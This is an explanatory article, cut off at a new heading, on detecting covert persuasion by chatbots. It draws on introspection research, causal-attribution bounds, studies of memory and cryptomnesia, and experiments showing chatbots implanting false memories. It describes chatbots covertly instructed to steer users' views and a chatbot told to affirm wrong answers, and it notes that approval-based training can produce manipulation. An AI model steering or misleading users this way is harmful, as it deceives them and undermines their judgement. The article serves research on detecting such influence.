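# Detecting persuasion that users experience as their own discovery

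## What would distinguish a steered belief from one's own insight

Covert persuasion is an attempt to change someone's belief or choice while hiding that aim from them. Salespeople and lobbyists practised it long before computers existed. Chatbots built on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to write fluent replies, can now do it in private conversations with millions of people at once. Research on the subject draws as much on the psychology of self-knowledge as on computer science, and much of its arithmetic comes from epidemiology.

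Suppose a company has instructed its chatbot to turn users against trams. A woman who doesn't know this, and who has no firm view, asks the chatbot whether her city should build a tram line. Over twenty minutes it answers her questions accurately, but it brings up construction overruns early and passenger gains late, and it asks her more than once how many buses the same money would buy. She works out the number herself, decides that buses are the better choice, and tells a friend that she has thought the matter through.

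### What makes a change steered

A steered change is a change of belief that would not have happened without the persuader's influence. This definition is counterfactual because it depends on what the woman would have concluded after talking to a chatbot without the instruction. If she would still have come to prefer buses, the company tried to steer her but made no difference. If she would have stayed undecided, her new view is a steered change. The transcript and her feeling of having worked it out could be the same in both cases.

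Under this definition, a steered belief can still be true and rational. Buses may really be the better choice, her sum may be right, and she might keep her view after learning of the instruction and going over the question again. A fact-checker who found every sentence of the chat accurate would therefore not have shown that she reached her view unaided. Most real cases are probably mixtures like hers, where she did the sum but the chatbot picked which sum to do.

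The definition needs a baseline. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) favours estimating people's "natural shifts", the changes that would have happened anyway. Their opinions before the conversation are a less suitable baseline because, as the paper points out, people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes do them good, as when a news service brings a reader up to date. For the tram question, the result still depends on the comparison group. Comparing her with people who never opened a chatbot measures the effect of the whole conversation, including useful facts, while comparing her with people who used a neutral chatbot isolates the effect of the slant.

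If a steered belief can be true and well reasoned, what is wrong with steering? Carroll and colleagues point to covertness, which they define as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Someone who does not know about an attempt cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle distinguishes two things a manipulator might hide. One is the influence itself, as when people don't notice that the order of the options has swayed their choice. The other is the intent behind the influence. The woman knows the chatbot is affecting her, since she came to it for information, but she mistakes its purpose and so never asks herself whether to resist.

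Noggle doubts that manipulation can be defined as hidden influence. A teenager nagging for a phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants, yet most people call both manipulative. Concealment is therefore one of several ways to manipulate someone, though it is the one that matters for beliefs that people take to be their own.

Harm does not fully explain the objection either, because most people think manipulation can wrong someone even when it benefits them. The usual explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that it normally leaves the choice with the target and that even an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation (her main example is courtship). Massimo Renzo's account seems to fit the tram case better. He argues that the manipulator uses the target's reasoning instead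 of switching it off, so that her capacity to respond to reasons serves someone else's end. That would explain why the company cannot defend itself by pointing out that she thought carefully.

An AI system can steer a user's beliefs without anyone intending it to. Carroll and colleagues note that a system can learn manipulative behavior from the human text it imitates, or from training that rewards approval or clicks. Philosophers disagree on whether unintended influence counts as manipulation, but the counterfactual test applies either way.

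### What a person can miss

When someone says "I had no idea it was affecting me", the remark can cover at least five different failures. The woman with the tram question could miss any of these:

- that the source was biased, because she takes the chatbot's selection of facts for a fair one;
- that it influenced her, because she noticed the slant and believes she allowed for it;
- that the idea came from it, because she remembers the comparison with buses as her own thought;
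- that her view changed, because she now recalls having always had doubts about trams;
- that someone intended the change, because she puts the slant down to an accident of how engineers built the system.

In practice, one of these can occur without the others, so a study that measures one has not measured the rest. For example, a participant who ticks "the assistant seemed one-sided" has reported bias but not awareness of influence, which would be a report that something affected their own view.

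They also call for different evidence. An outsider with access to the chatbot's instructions and a sample of its answers could check for bias and intent. A saved transcript would show who first mentioned buses, and an opinion survey from the week before would show whether her view moved. Influence is harder to establish because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and neither the instructions nor the transcript shows the latter.

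### Looking inward for the cause

The woman herself may be unable to supply the missing half. In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments and argued that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced them, sometimes unaware of their own response, and sometimes aware of both but not of the link between them.

Their most telling example was already more than forty years old. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When participants had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Asked how they thought of it, they gave replies such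 as "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint, and even those reports are doubtful. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord helped no one, but when he gave some participants this useless hint before the real one, all of them credited the twirling. The real hint had steered participants to a solution that was correct, and they understood why it worked.

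In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect.

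To test whether that third reflected partial insight, the experimenters divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the cue had actually influenced. They estimated the second number by subtracting the target answers of students who had not seen the cue from those of students who had. The ratio ran from 0 to 244% across the eight words, so the reports did not track the influence. For some words nobody reported a real effect, and for others far more students reported an effect than could have undergone one. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for causes judge which ones sound plausible, without looking inward at all, and are right when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. (Sincerely giving reasons that were not the real cause is called confabulation.) If a chatbot steers users while supplying good arguments, then on this account they will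 credit the arguments, which will always sound like the more plausible cause.

The paper has well-known weaknesses, some of which its authors listed. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Virtually all denied that position had mattered, but some may have done so to avoid looking silly. A cue can also influence an answer without being its main cause, so a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have given the main reason for their answer.

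The main reply came a year later, from the psychologists Smith and Miller. They objected that the thesis was unfalsifiable as stated, that several of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of one study showed clear evidence of self-knowledge. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that meant subjects could not know them. It may be unfair to say that people lack self-knowledge because they don't know how two experimental groups differed when they were in only one of them, but that difference determines whether a change was steered.

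More recent work has strengthened the defence of introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested introspection on that process in five studies with a total of 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all the same choices,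 which suggests that they were not merely guessing from their own behaviour.

The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled, because people can know how much a consideration influenced their decision without knowing who led them to give it that weight. The woman may correctly report that cost mattered most in her decision about the tram and still not know why it mattered so much to her.

Asking more pointed questions does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour may lead them to say yes, because survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

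### Counting steered changes with a control group

Researchers can estimate the effect of steering across a group, even though no one can observe it in a single user. In a randomised comparison, chance decides which participants talk to the chatbot instructed to steer them (the treated group) and which talk to a neutral one (the control group). With enough people, the groups start out alike in their prior opinions and in everything else, so a later gap between them reflects the instruction. Careful researchers also preregister the study by filing a dated plan, before collecting data, of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Otherwise a team could ask twenty opinion questions and report only the one on which the groups differed. By the usual statistical standard, about one in twenty will seem to show an effect even if the chatbot had none.

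Because studies use different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. If opinions on the tram, scored from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 25 points, then a 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the exact middle of the group to above about 58% of it.

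Other studies count how many people adopt a view. Suppose 12 of every 100 treated users come to oppose the tram, against 7 of every 100 controls, in groups large enough that the gap is unlikely to be chance (100 people in each would be too few). About 7 of those 12 treated users would presumably have come to oppose it anyway. The other 5 make the attributable share 42%, which is the proportion of observed changes that would not have occurred without the influence.

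It is only a minimum, however, because some users may react against the chatbot and reject a view they would otherwise have adopted. If so, fewer than 7 of the 12 treated adopters would have adopted the view anyway, and the chatbot's influence must account for more than 5. All three columns below fit the same experimental result.

| Users per 100 | Chatbot puts off nobody | Chatbot puts off 3 | Chatbot puts off 7 |
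|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the view either way | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Adopt it only with the chatbot | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Adopt it only without the chatbot | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Never adopt it | 88 | 85 | 81 |
| Share of treated adoptions that are steered | 42% | 67% | 100% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general rule. Write *t* for the adoption rate among treated users and *c* for the rate among controls. If nothing distorts the comparison, the share lies between

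max(0, *t* − *c*) / *t* and min(*t*, 1 − *c*) / *t*.

For rates of 12% and 7%, the range runs from 42% to 100%. It is narrower when a view is already popular. For rates of 80% and 60%, only 40 users in 100 would not have adopted the view without the chatbot, so the chatbot can account for at most 40 of the 80 adoptions. The range is then 25% to 50%. Tian and Pearl prove that no analysis of the same data can narrow these ranges without further assumptions.

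The lower figure is exact if two conditions hold. The first is no confounding, meaning that no outside factor affects both who gets the influence and who adopts the view. Randomisation ensures this. The second is monotonicity, meaning that the influence never prevents an adoption that would otherwise have happened. Whether persuasion satisfies monotonicity is open to dispute. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) treats it as plausible for persuasive messages, since they push in one direction. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) stresses that it can fail even in a randomised trial. In a version of its example adapted to chatbots, there are two equally large groups of users. The chatbot raises adoption of a view from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. Overall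 adoption falls from 45% to 25%, and the simple formula gives a share of minus 80%, as though the persuasion had only backfired. Yet in the first group at least 30 of every 40 adoptions are due to the chatbot, so at least 60% of all treated adoptions are steered. Background information about users can therefore reveal steering that the overall average hides. Users may react less against persuasion they don't notice than against open campaigning, which would make monotonicity a safer assumption here, but this is a guess that still needs to be checked.

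The share also depends on which group it is measured against. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* uses a "persuasion rate", the fraction persuaded among people who would not otherwise have acted. In the tram example, assuming monotonicity, that is 5 out of 93, or about 5%. The same experiment therefore supports both "the chatbot persuaded one in twenty of those open to persuasion" and "the chatbot produced two in five of the conversions". For opinions measured on a graded scale instead of yes or no, *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives comparable limits.

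None of this identifies the steered individuals. Even if the share is exactly 42%, the data don't show which 5 of the 12 adopters per 100 treated users would otherwise have thought differently. Each user had only one conversation, so we can't observe what they would have believed after the other. If nothing more is known about an adopter, the chance that they were steered is 42%. Courts deciding whether a product caused an illness have often asked for a doubling of the risk, because that guarantees a probability of causation of at least one half. Twelve against seven is less than a doubling, though the true share could still exceed one half if the chatbot deterred some people who would otherwise have adopted the belief.

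More data can occasionally settle a single case. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients assigned to the drug died, against 14 of 1,000 without it, so only 12.5% of the deaths in the drug group were attributable to the drug. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, against 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. The trial implies that 28 of those 2,000 people would die if none of them took the drug, and the deaths among the avoiders account for all 28. Nobody who chose the drug would therefore have died without it, so it killed Mr. A. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they made up the numbers, and real figures will seldom give such a clear answer. But people who seek out a chatbot's advice may likewise differ from people whom a researcher assigns to it, so the share measured in a trial may be wrong for the woman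 who went looking for an answer about trams.

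## Remembering another's idea as one's own, from group tasks to chatbots

The woman with the tram question may later remember the comparison with buses as her own thought, although the chatbot raised it. Psychologists were studying such mistakes decades before chatbots could hold a conversation. Source monitoring is the mental process of judging where a memory or idea came from, and source misattribution is assigning it to the wrong origin. Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is sincerely claiming another person's idea as one's own.

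### How people judge where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that most researchers now use, in which people infer a memory's origin from its qualities. These include sensory details, such as the sound of a voice or the look of a page, the time and place, feelings, and traces of the mental work the person was doing at the time, which psychologists call cognitive operations. According to Loterre, a French database of scientific terms, people attribute a memory to their own imagination if it contains more traces of cognitive operations, and to something they perceived if it is rich in the other qualities.

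The woman will probably credit the chatbot if she can still picture its sentence about buses on her screen, and herself if she instead remembers the effort of dividing one cost by another.

Most judgements about where a memory came from are quick and automatic, but people can also reason their way to a source, which takes longer. In an example from *Memory of Fictional Information*, a reader remembers sitting in a certain armchair with a novel and infers from this that a piece of information came from the novel.

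The quick method of judging where a memory came from works only when different sources leave different traces, and in a chat the traces are similar. The user's words and the chatbot's appear in the same window, on the same subject, a few seconds apart, and the user is thinking hard throughout. When the features of a memory don't reveal its source, people fall back on cues such as familiarity or ease of processing, and they can mistake that ease for a sign that they produced the material themselves (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Memory Gap*). Because language models write very fluent text, Zindulka and colleagues suspect that working with them creates especially convincing illusions of authorship.

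People usually remember what they have produced better than what they have only read or heard, which psychologists call the generation effect. But they can remember an idea well without remembering whose it was, and producing material can even harm memory for its source when their own contributions closely resemble other people's.

### Brown and Murphy's three-stage task

The psychologists Brown and Murphy introduced the standard laboratory test in 1989. First, the members of a small group take turns giving answers, for example by naming members of a category. Later, each person tries to write down only the answers they gave themselves ("recall own"), and anyone who includes a partner's answer has claimed it as their own. Finally, each person tries to produce answers that nobody gave before ("generate new"), and anyone who writes down a partner's earlier answer has mistaken an old idea for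 a new one.

Published rates of cryptomnesia vary widely, apparently because some count answers and others count people. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that participants took over other people's ideas in 3 to 9% of cases. The Marginalian (2014) quotes an account in which 75% of participants plagiarised at least once when recalling their own answers and 70% did so when generating new ones. Someone who writes down 16 answers, each with a 7% chance of belonging to somebody else, has a 69% chance of at least one such error.

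Brown and Murphy also required people to give a fixed number of answers. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) repeats an earlier objection that this produces many low-confidence guesses, and that some participants may knowingly write down a partner's answer to complete the list. Later experimenters therefore let people leave blanks and told them not to guess, but the errors persisted.

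In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), a computer replaced the human partner. Participants took turns with it to find words in letter puzzles, then tried to recall the words they themselves had found. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that people claim a machine's ideas more readily than a person's. The participants may have plagiarised more because it is hard to remember who found a word in a letter puzzle.

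### What happens when people improve an idea

In these tasks, people mostly heard an idea once, whereas in a long conversation they take ideas up, adapt them and add to them. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, added a stage to imitate this. After a group had produced its ideas, participants imagined and rated a quarter of them, thought of improvements to another quarter, heard a third quarter again, and did nothing more with the rest. A week later they tried to recall their own ideas.

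Improving ideas helped people recall their own as much as imagining them did, but only improving made people claim more of other people's ideas. In a second experiment, Stark and colleagues offered money for avoiding plagiarism and found the same pattern, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

*Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) reports from the pair's earlier work that improving an idea once can triple the number of plagiarised ideas, and improving it twice can raise the number to as much as 13 times the baseline. A longer delay between the first session and the test increases the effect. However, these multiples start from low baselines and depend on what the researchers count.

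Perfect and Stark then tested whether personal relevance was the cause. Someone who improves another person's idea of using a brick as a doorstop might picture it in their own hallway, painted to match the walls, and later conclude from these details that the idea was theirs. If so, improving an idea for somebody else should lead to fewer of these mistakes. In two experiments, groups of four students suggested uses for objects such as bricks and paper clips, or ways to improve their university, their city centre and student life. Each participant then wrote three improvements to some of the ideas to suit their own lives, and three to others to suit someone over 65. A week later, 27 people completed the recall test in the first experiment and 29 in the second.

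Whom the improvements were for made almost no difference. Of the ideas that people wrote down as their own, the following shares belonged to someone else:

| What participants did with the idea | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined it | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved it for themselves | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved it for an older person | 36.2% | 41.1% |

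The share roughly doubled, but in the first experiment the number of plagiarised ideas rose about fivefold, from 0.26 per person to almost 1.4. The share rose less because improving the ideas also helped people recall ones that were truly theirs.

Perfect and Stark had already tested two other explanations. The first was that improved ideas are richer in detail, but participants who imagined ideas that somebody else had improved did not claim them more often. The second was that people claim good ideas. The researchers told participants that judges had rated their ideas, but assigned the ratings arbitrarily. The number of improvements predicted which ideas people later claimed as their own, and the supposed quality did not. Whether a partner professed to be an expert made no difference either. Both quality and expertise did affect plagiarism when people tried to produce new ideas, so a source's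 credibility may matter more for what people later think up than for what they remember having said.

The remaining explanation is the mental work itself. Improving an idea requires people to generate something, as coming up with it would have. If, a week later, the memory of hearing the idea has faded but the memory of working on it has not, what they remember resembles an idea of their own. Perfect and Stark conclude that general familiarity or fluency can't be the reason, since imagining an idea strengthened memory as much as improving it but did not lead people to claim it as their own. That counts against part of Zindulka and colleagues' suspicion about fluent text, although these experiments varied what people did with an idea, not how easy it was to read.

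The woman who works out how many buses the money for a tram line would buy is doing something close to improving another's idea, as is a person who edits a writing assistant's one-sided suggestions into an essay. A persuader who gets users to develop an argument may make them more likely to claim it as their own later. This is an inference, because the laboratory studies used harmless suggestions about bricks and student life.

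### People also give their own ideas away

People may also take credit for an idea because they like having the credit. Studies of shared work give this explanation some support. When Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked couples about housework, and students and supervisors about a thesis, the shares people claimed often added up to more than 100%.

The standard task could not detect the opposite error, crediting a partner with one's own idea, because participants were not asked to recall what their partners had said. In an experiment by Hollins and colleagues that did test this, 40 people worked in pairs, taking turns to name items in categories such as fruits, sports and clothing. A day later and again after a week, half of them tried to recall their own answers and half their partner's. The lists of partners' answers contained about twice as many source errors as the lists of own answers, so people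 listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than the reverse.

People put more of their own answers on the wrong list because they remember their own better, not because they are generous. When the researchers instead calculated the share of ideas from each source that were misattributed, the difference largely disappeared. In a follow-up, 19 people sorted everything they could recall into two columns. After a week, they had put 17.2% of their own ideas in the partner's column and 22.1% of the partner's in their own, a gap that could be chance in so small a group. On this evidence, ordinary confusion explains the errors at least as well as vanity. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, likewise identifies source monitoring as the most plausible account of unconscious plagiarism.

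Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which participants thought of ways to improve half of the ideas from an earlier session with a partner. Among the ideas they had left alone, participants more often credited their own ideas to their partner than claimed their partner's ideas as their own. Improving the ideas reversed this pattern.

Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) are often cited on whether people would make fewer errors if they paid attention to where ideas came from. They showed participants a mixture of old and new ideas and asked who had produced each one. In every experiment, participants credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed others' ideas as their own. Hollins and colleagues suspect that group size contributed to this, since a person who has forgotten the source and worked in a large group is more likely to be right by guessing "someone else".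 They also cite the 1997 experiments as evidence that people may neglect the source altogether when the memory task is demanding, because they are busy trying to find any answer.

Other results fit this idea of neglect. In *Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember*, people saw some pictures, imagined others and then tried several times to recall them. They were especially likely to call an imagined picture "seen" if the earlier attempts had not required them to consider where each item came from. Someone who repeats an argument to friends several times without thinking about its origin may make a similar mistake about its source.

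People who had improved another person's idea were still more likely to remember it as their own when Stark and Perfect made them judge the source of each idea explicitly. A direct question can correct the mistakes of people who had not thought about the source, but it helps less when they misremember the source, as they may after working on an idea.

### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka and colleagues extended this research to chatbots in a preregistered experiment with 184 adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or how students could divide the work on a group essay, and entered five ideas of one to three words for each. On alternate problems they had help from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. They had to copy its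 words and could edit the copied text only by deleting from it. On the other problems, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting.

Participants then wrote a sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working with and without the chatbot. This produced four combinations of human or AI idea with human or AI sentence. About a week later they saw the 40 sentences again, without the short ideas, mixed with 20 sentences they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea and the sentence had each come from them alone or with AI support, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

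The table gives the paper's estimates:

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The second row matters most for covert persuasion. When the chatbot supplied the idea and the participant wrote it up, participants mostly remembered the idea as their own, so they identified its source less accurately than chance. Writing a sentence about someone else's idea is again much like improving it.

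Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower in this combination than when people worked alone, which means accuracy fell from 92% to about 38%. Odds are the number of correct answers for every wrong one. Without AI, 92.4% of answers were correct and 7.6% were wrong, so the odds were 92.4 / 7.6, or about 12.2. Reducing that by 95% leaves about 0.61 correct answers for every wrong one, and 0.61 / 1.61 is about 38%. The reported figure is easy to misread as a 95% drop in accuracy, which would leave fewer than 5% of answers correct.

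When the idea was a person's own but AI wrote the sentence, the odds of a correct answer were 86% lower, or about 63% correct by the same calculation. When people used AI for both, they got 79% right. If the two penalties had multiplied, the odds would have been 12.2 × 0.05 × 0.14, or roughly 8% correct. The actual odds were about 45 times as high as that prediction.

More AI use may not have improved memory. People may instead have remembered who wrote a sentence and assumed that the writer also had the idea. This shortcut gives the right answer whenever the idea and sentence came from the same source and the wrong answer whenever they did not, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The test encouraged the shortcut by showing the sentence without the idea. Zindulka and colleagues advise people who must rely on memory to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. If the shortcut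 explains the result, that advice would help people give the right answer without helping them remember whose idea it was.

To separate memory from guessing, the researchers fitted a multinomial processing tree, a computational model that breaks each answer into steps: a person recognises a solution or doesn't, then remembers its source or doesn't, and guesses if memory fails. They estimated that people recognised 86% of the solutions they had worked on. When people recognised a solution, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they answered "with AI" for 43% of ideas and 60% of sentences, so they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the chatbot.

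For a recognised idea that came from the chatbot, these estimates predict 65% correct answers (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43). This is far above the 38% that participants scored when they wrote up an AI idea, because the model averages over all four combinations. But someone who remembered no sources and guessed "with AI" 43% of the time would also have scored slightly better than 38%. Something was probably leading participants to the wrong answer, and the obvious candidate is their memory of having written the sentence. Zindulka and colleagues also had to model ideas and sentences separately because a joint model could not reproduce how closely the two answers were related.

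Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. When they had worked alone, they were about 11 points more confident in correct answers about an idea's source than in incorrect ones. For AI ideas that they had written up themselves, the gap was less than one point. At the end, they overestimated how many answers they had got right by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These are relative figures, so an average participant who had half of the ideas right would have guessed 56%. Participants' estimates for ideas were barely related to their actual scores.

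Some participants may have recognised the chatbot's style instead of remembering its contribution, and 58% mentioned cues such as tone, grammar or length. The researchers reply that people trying to spot AI-written text are usually right only 50 to 55% of the time, whereas these participants correctly identified who wrote a sentence roughly 80 to 90% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because participants also knew their own style. But style would reveal much less about who had an idea than about who wrote a sentence.

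The experiment covered one session, one chatbot and deliberately uncontroversial problems, and participants couldn't consult their old chats. Many people can consult theirs outside the laboratory, which is why Zindulka and colleagues recommend tools that record authorship. The participants also knew they were working with AI and had no reason to suspect that it was meant to influence them.

### False details from a chatbot

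People can also misremember what a chatbot told them as coming from a third source, such as an article or an event they witnessed. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 180 people, who each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, one group had no further contact with the material, two groups read either an honest or a misleading AI summary, and two discussed the article with either an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading versions mixed false details with accurate points.

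Everyone then answered yes, no or unsure to 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Five of the questions concerned the false details (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false details and the fewest true ones as part of the article. They were also less confident in their accurate memories than people in the honest conditions. The comparison with the honest chatbot matters most because it isolates the effect of the false details.

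The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, while Hedrih describes the increase as slight and compatible with chance. Either way, conversation led to more false memories than reading did. Discussing a false detail may require the kind of mental work that makes it hard to remember where a memory came from, though a chatbot also has more chances to repeat the detail. Participants were tested immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the errors lasted.

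An earlier experiment by the same group included a delay. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Participants got these questions from a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model to respond to their answers. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce what they said, so it praised wrong answers and added detail to them. A control group received no misleading questions.

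| Condition | False memories at once | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Responsive chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are average shares of the five misleading items, not shares of people, despite the paper's occasional wording that 36.4% of users "were misled". The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey. The responsive chatbot was apparently worse because of its feedback, not the chat format alone. People who used it were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, while confidence in true memories was similar across groups.

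Chan and colleagues stress that false memories in the responsive-chatbot group stayed constant over the week. But the control group's nearly doubled, so the gap between the groups narrowed. Compared with the control group, at least 70% of the chatbot group's false memories were attributable to the chatbot session at first, and at least 45% a week later. Much of that effect comes from the misleading questions, which the survey also contained. Compared with the survey group, at least 41% were attributable to the responsive chatbot at first, and at least 21% a week later.

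None of this shows that anyone changed their mind. A reader who wrongly remembers an article as containing a claim about Thai elections may not believe the claim, and the questions in *Slip Through the Chat* were only about what the article had contained. Someone can misremember a chatbot's idea about plastic waste as their own and still think it a poor one. Conversely, the woman could remember that the chatbot had brought up buses and still hold a belief it had steered her toward. But if she forgot the source and later learned of the company's instruction, she would not know which of her reasons to reconsider. None of these experiments measured both misremembered sources and changed beliefs in the same people, which researchers would have to do to find out how often the two go together.

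## Forgetting one's earlier opinion and defending a swapped one

Someone who forgets where an idea came from may still know that she has changed her mind. The woman with the tram question could forget that too, and leave the chat believing she had always doubted trams. Psychologists have produced this error by persuading people and then asking what they used to think. They have also attributed answers to people who never gave them. In the political surveys described below, people accepted about half of these answers as their own and could usually explain why they held the view.

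### Misremembering what one used to think

People who write an essay against their own opinion, and feel that they chose to, tend to move towards the position they argued for. Bem and McConnell (1970) measured participants' attitudes and, a week later, had them write such essays and then recall their earlier attitudes. According to Nisbett and Wilson, a control group remembered accurately. The essay writers' attitudes had moved substantially, but they reported thinking the same as before.

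Goethals and Reckman (1973) found a larger error in conversation, which is closer to the tram case. They surveyed high school students on 30 social issues, including busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they formed discussion groups of three students who all favoured busing or all opposed it. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, repeatedly used prepared, persuasive arguments against the other three. Students who had opposed busing became much more favourable to it, and most of those who had favoured it now opposed it.

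The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions as well as they could, warning that they would check the answers against the first survey. Students in a control group recalled theirs with high accuracy, but the persuaded students did not. On average, those who had originally favoured busing remembered opposing it, and even remembered stronger opposition than the students who really had opposed it. None of the persuaded students said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought. A user might describe a helpful chat in the same way.

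Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested the same idea with written arguments and a factual belief about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They recruited 128 American students for one experiment and 117 for another, all of whom had taken a clear side in an online survey at the start of term. Six to 11 weeks later, each student read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words on the research, arguing either for or against their view. They then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and tried to reproduce their answer from the start of term.

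In the table, 1 is the most extreme version of the side a student started on, 5 is unsure, and 9 is the opposite extreme.

| Text and experiment | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed, first | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Disagreed, second | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Agreed, first | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Agreed, second | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

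The beliefs of students who read the opposing text shifted by almost 1.8 points, and their memory of their original belief shifted three-quarters as far. Some of the memory shift is ordinary forgetting, since students who read a text they agreed with also remembered their old view as about 0.4 points milder than it was. People selected for extreme answers also usually give somewhat milder ones the next time. Subtracting the figures for students who read agreeing texts leaves a shift of about 1.4 points due to the opposing argument and an extra memory error of about 0.9 points. By this estimate, students failed to notice roughly two-thirds of the change the text caused.

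How well students remembered or understood the text was unrelated to how accurately they recalled their earlier belief. Wolfe and Williams suggest that people reconstruct an old belief rather than retrieve it, using whatever is foremost in their minds, which after reading is the text and the view they have just formed. In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed a related theory that people start from what they think now and assume they haven't changed much. That assumption is usually sensible, but it fails when someone has just persuaded them.

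The students may also have had little to remember. Few would have known the research on spanking, and Wolfe and Williams acknowledge that some may have made up their first answer on the spot. People may likewise start with little knowledge or opinion about many of the questions they take to a chatbot, including the woman's question about trams.

People can also report changes that did not happen. In several studies, participants read arguments on both sides of a controversy and then said that their attitudes had become more extreme, but their ratings before and after reading generally did not confirm this. Users who are asked whether a conversation changed their minds can therefore miss a real change or report one that did not happen.

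### From swapped photographs to altered surveys

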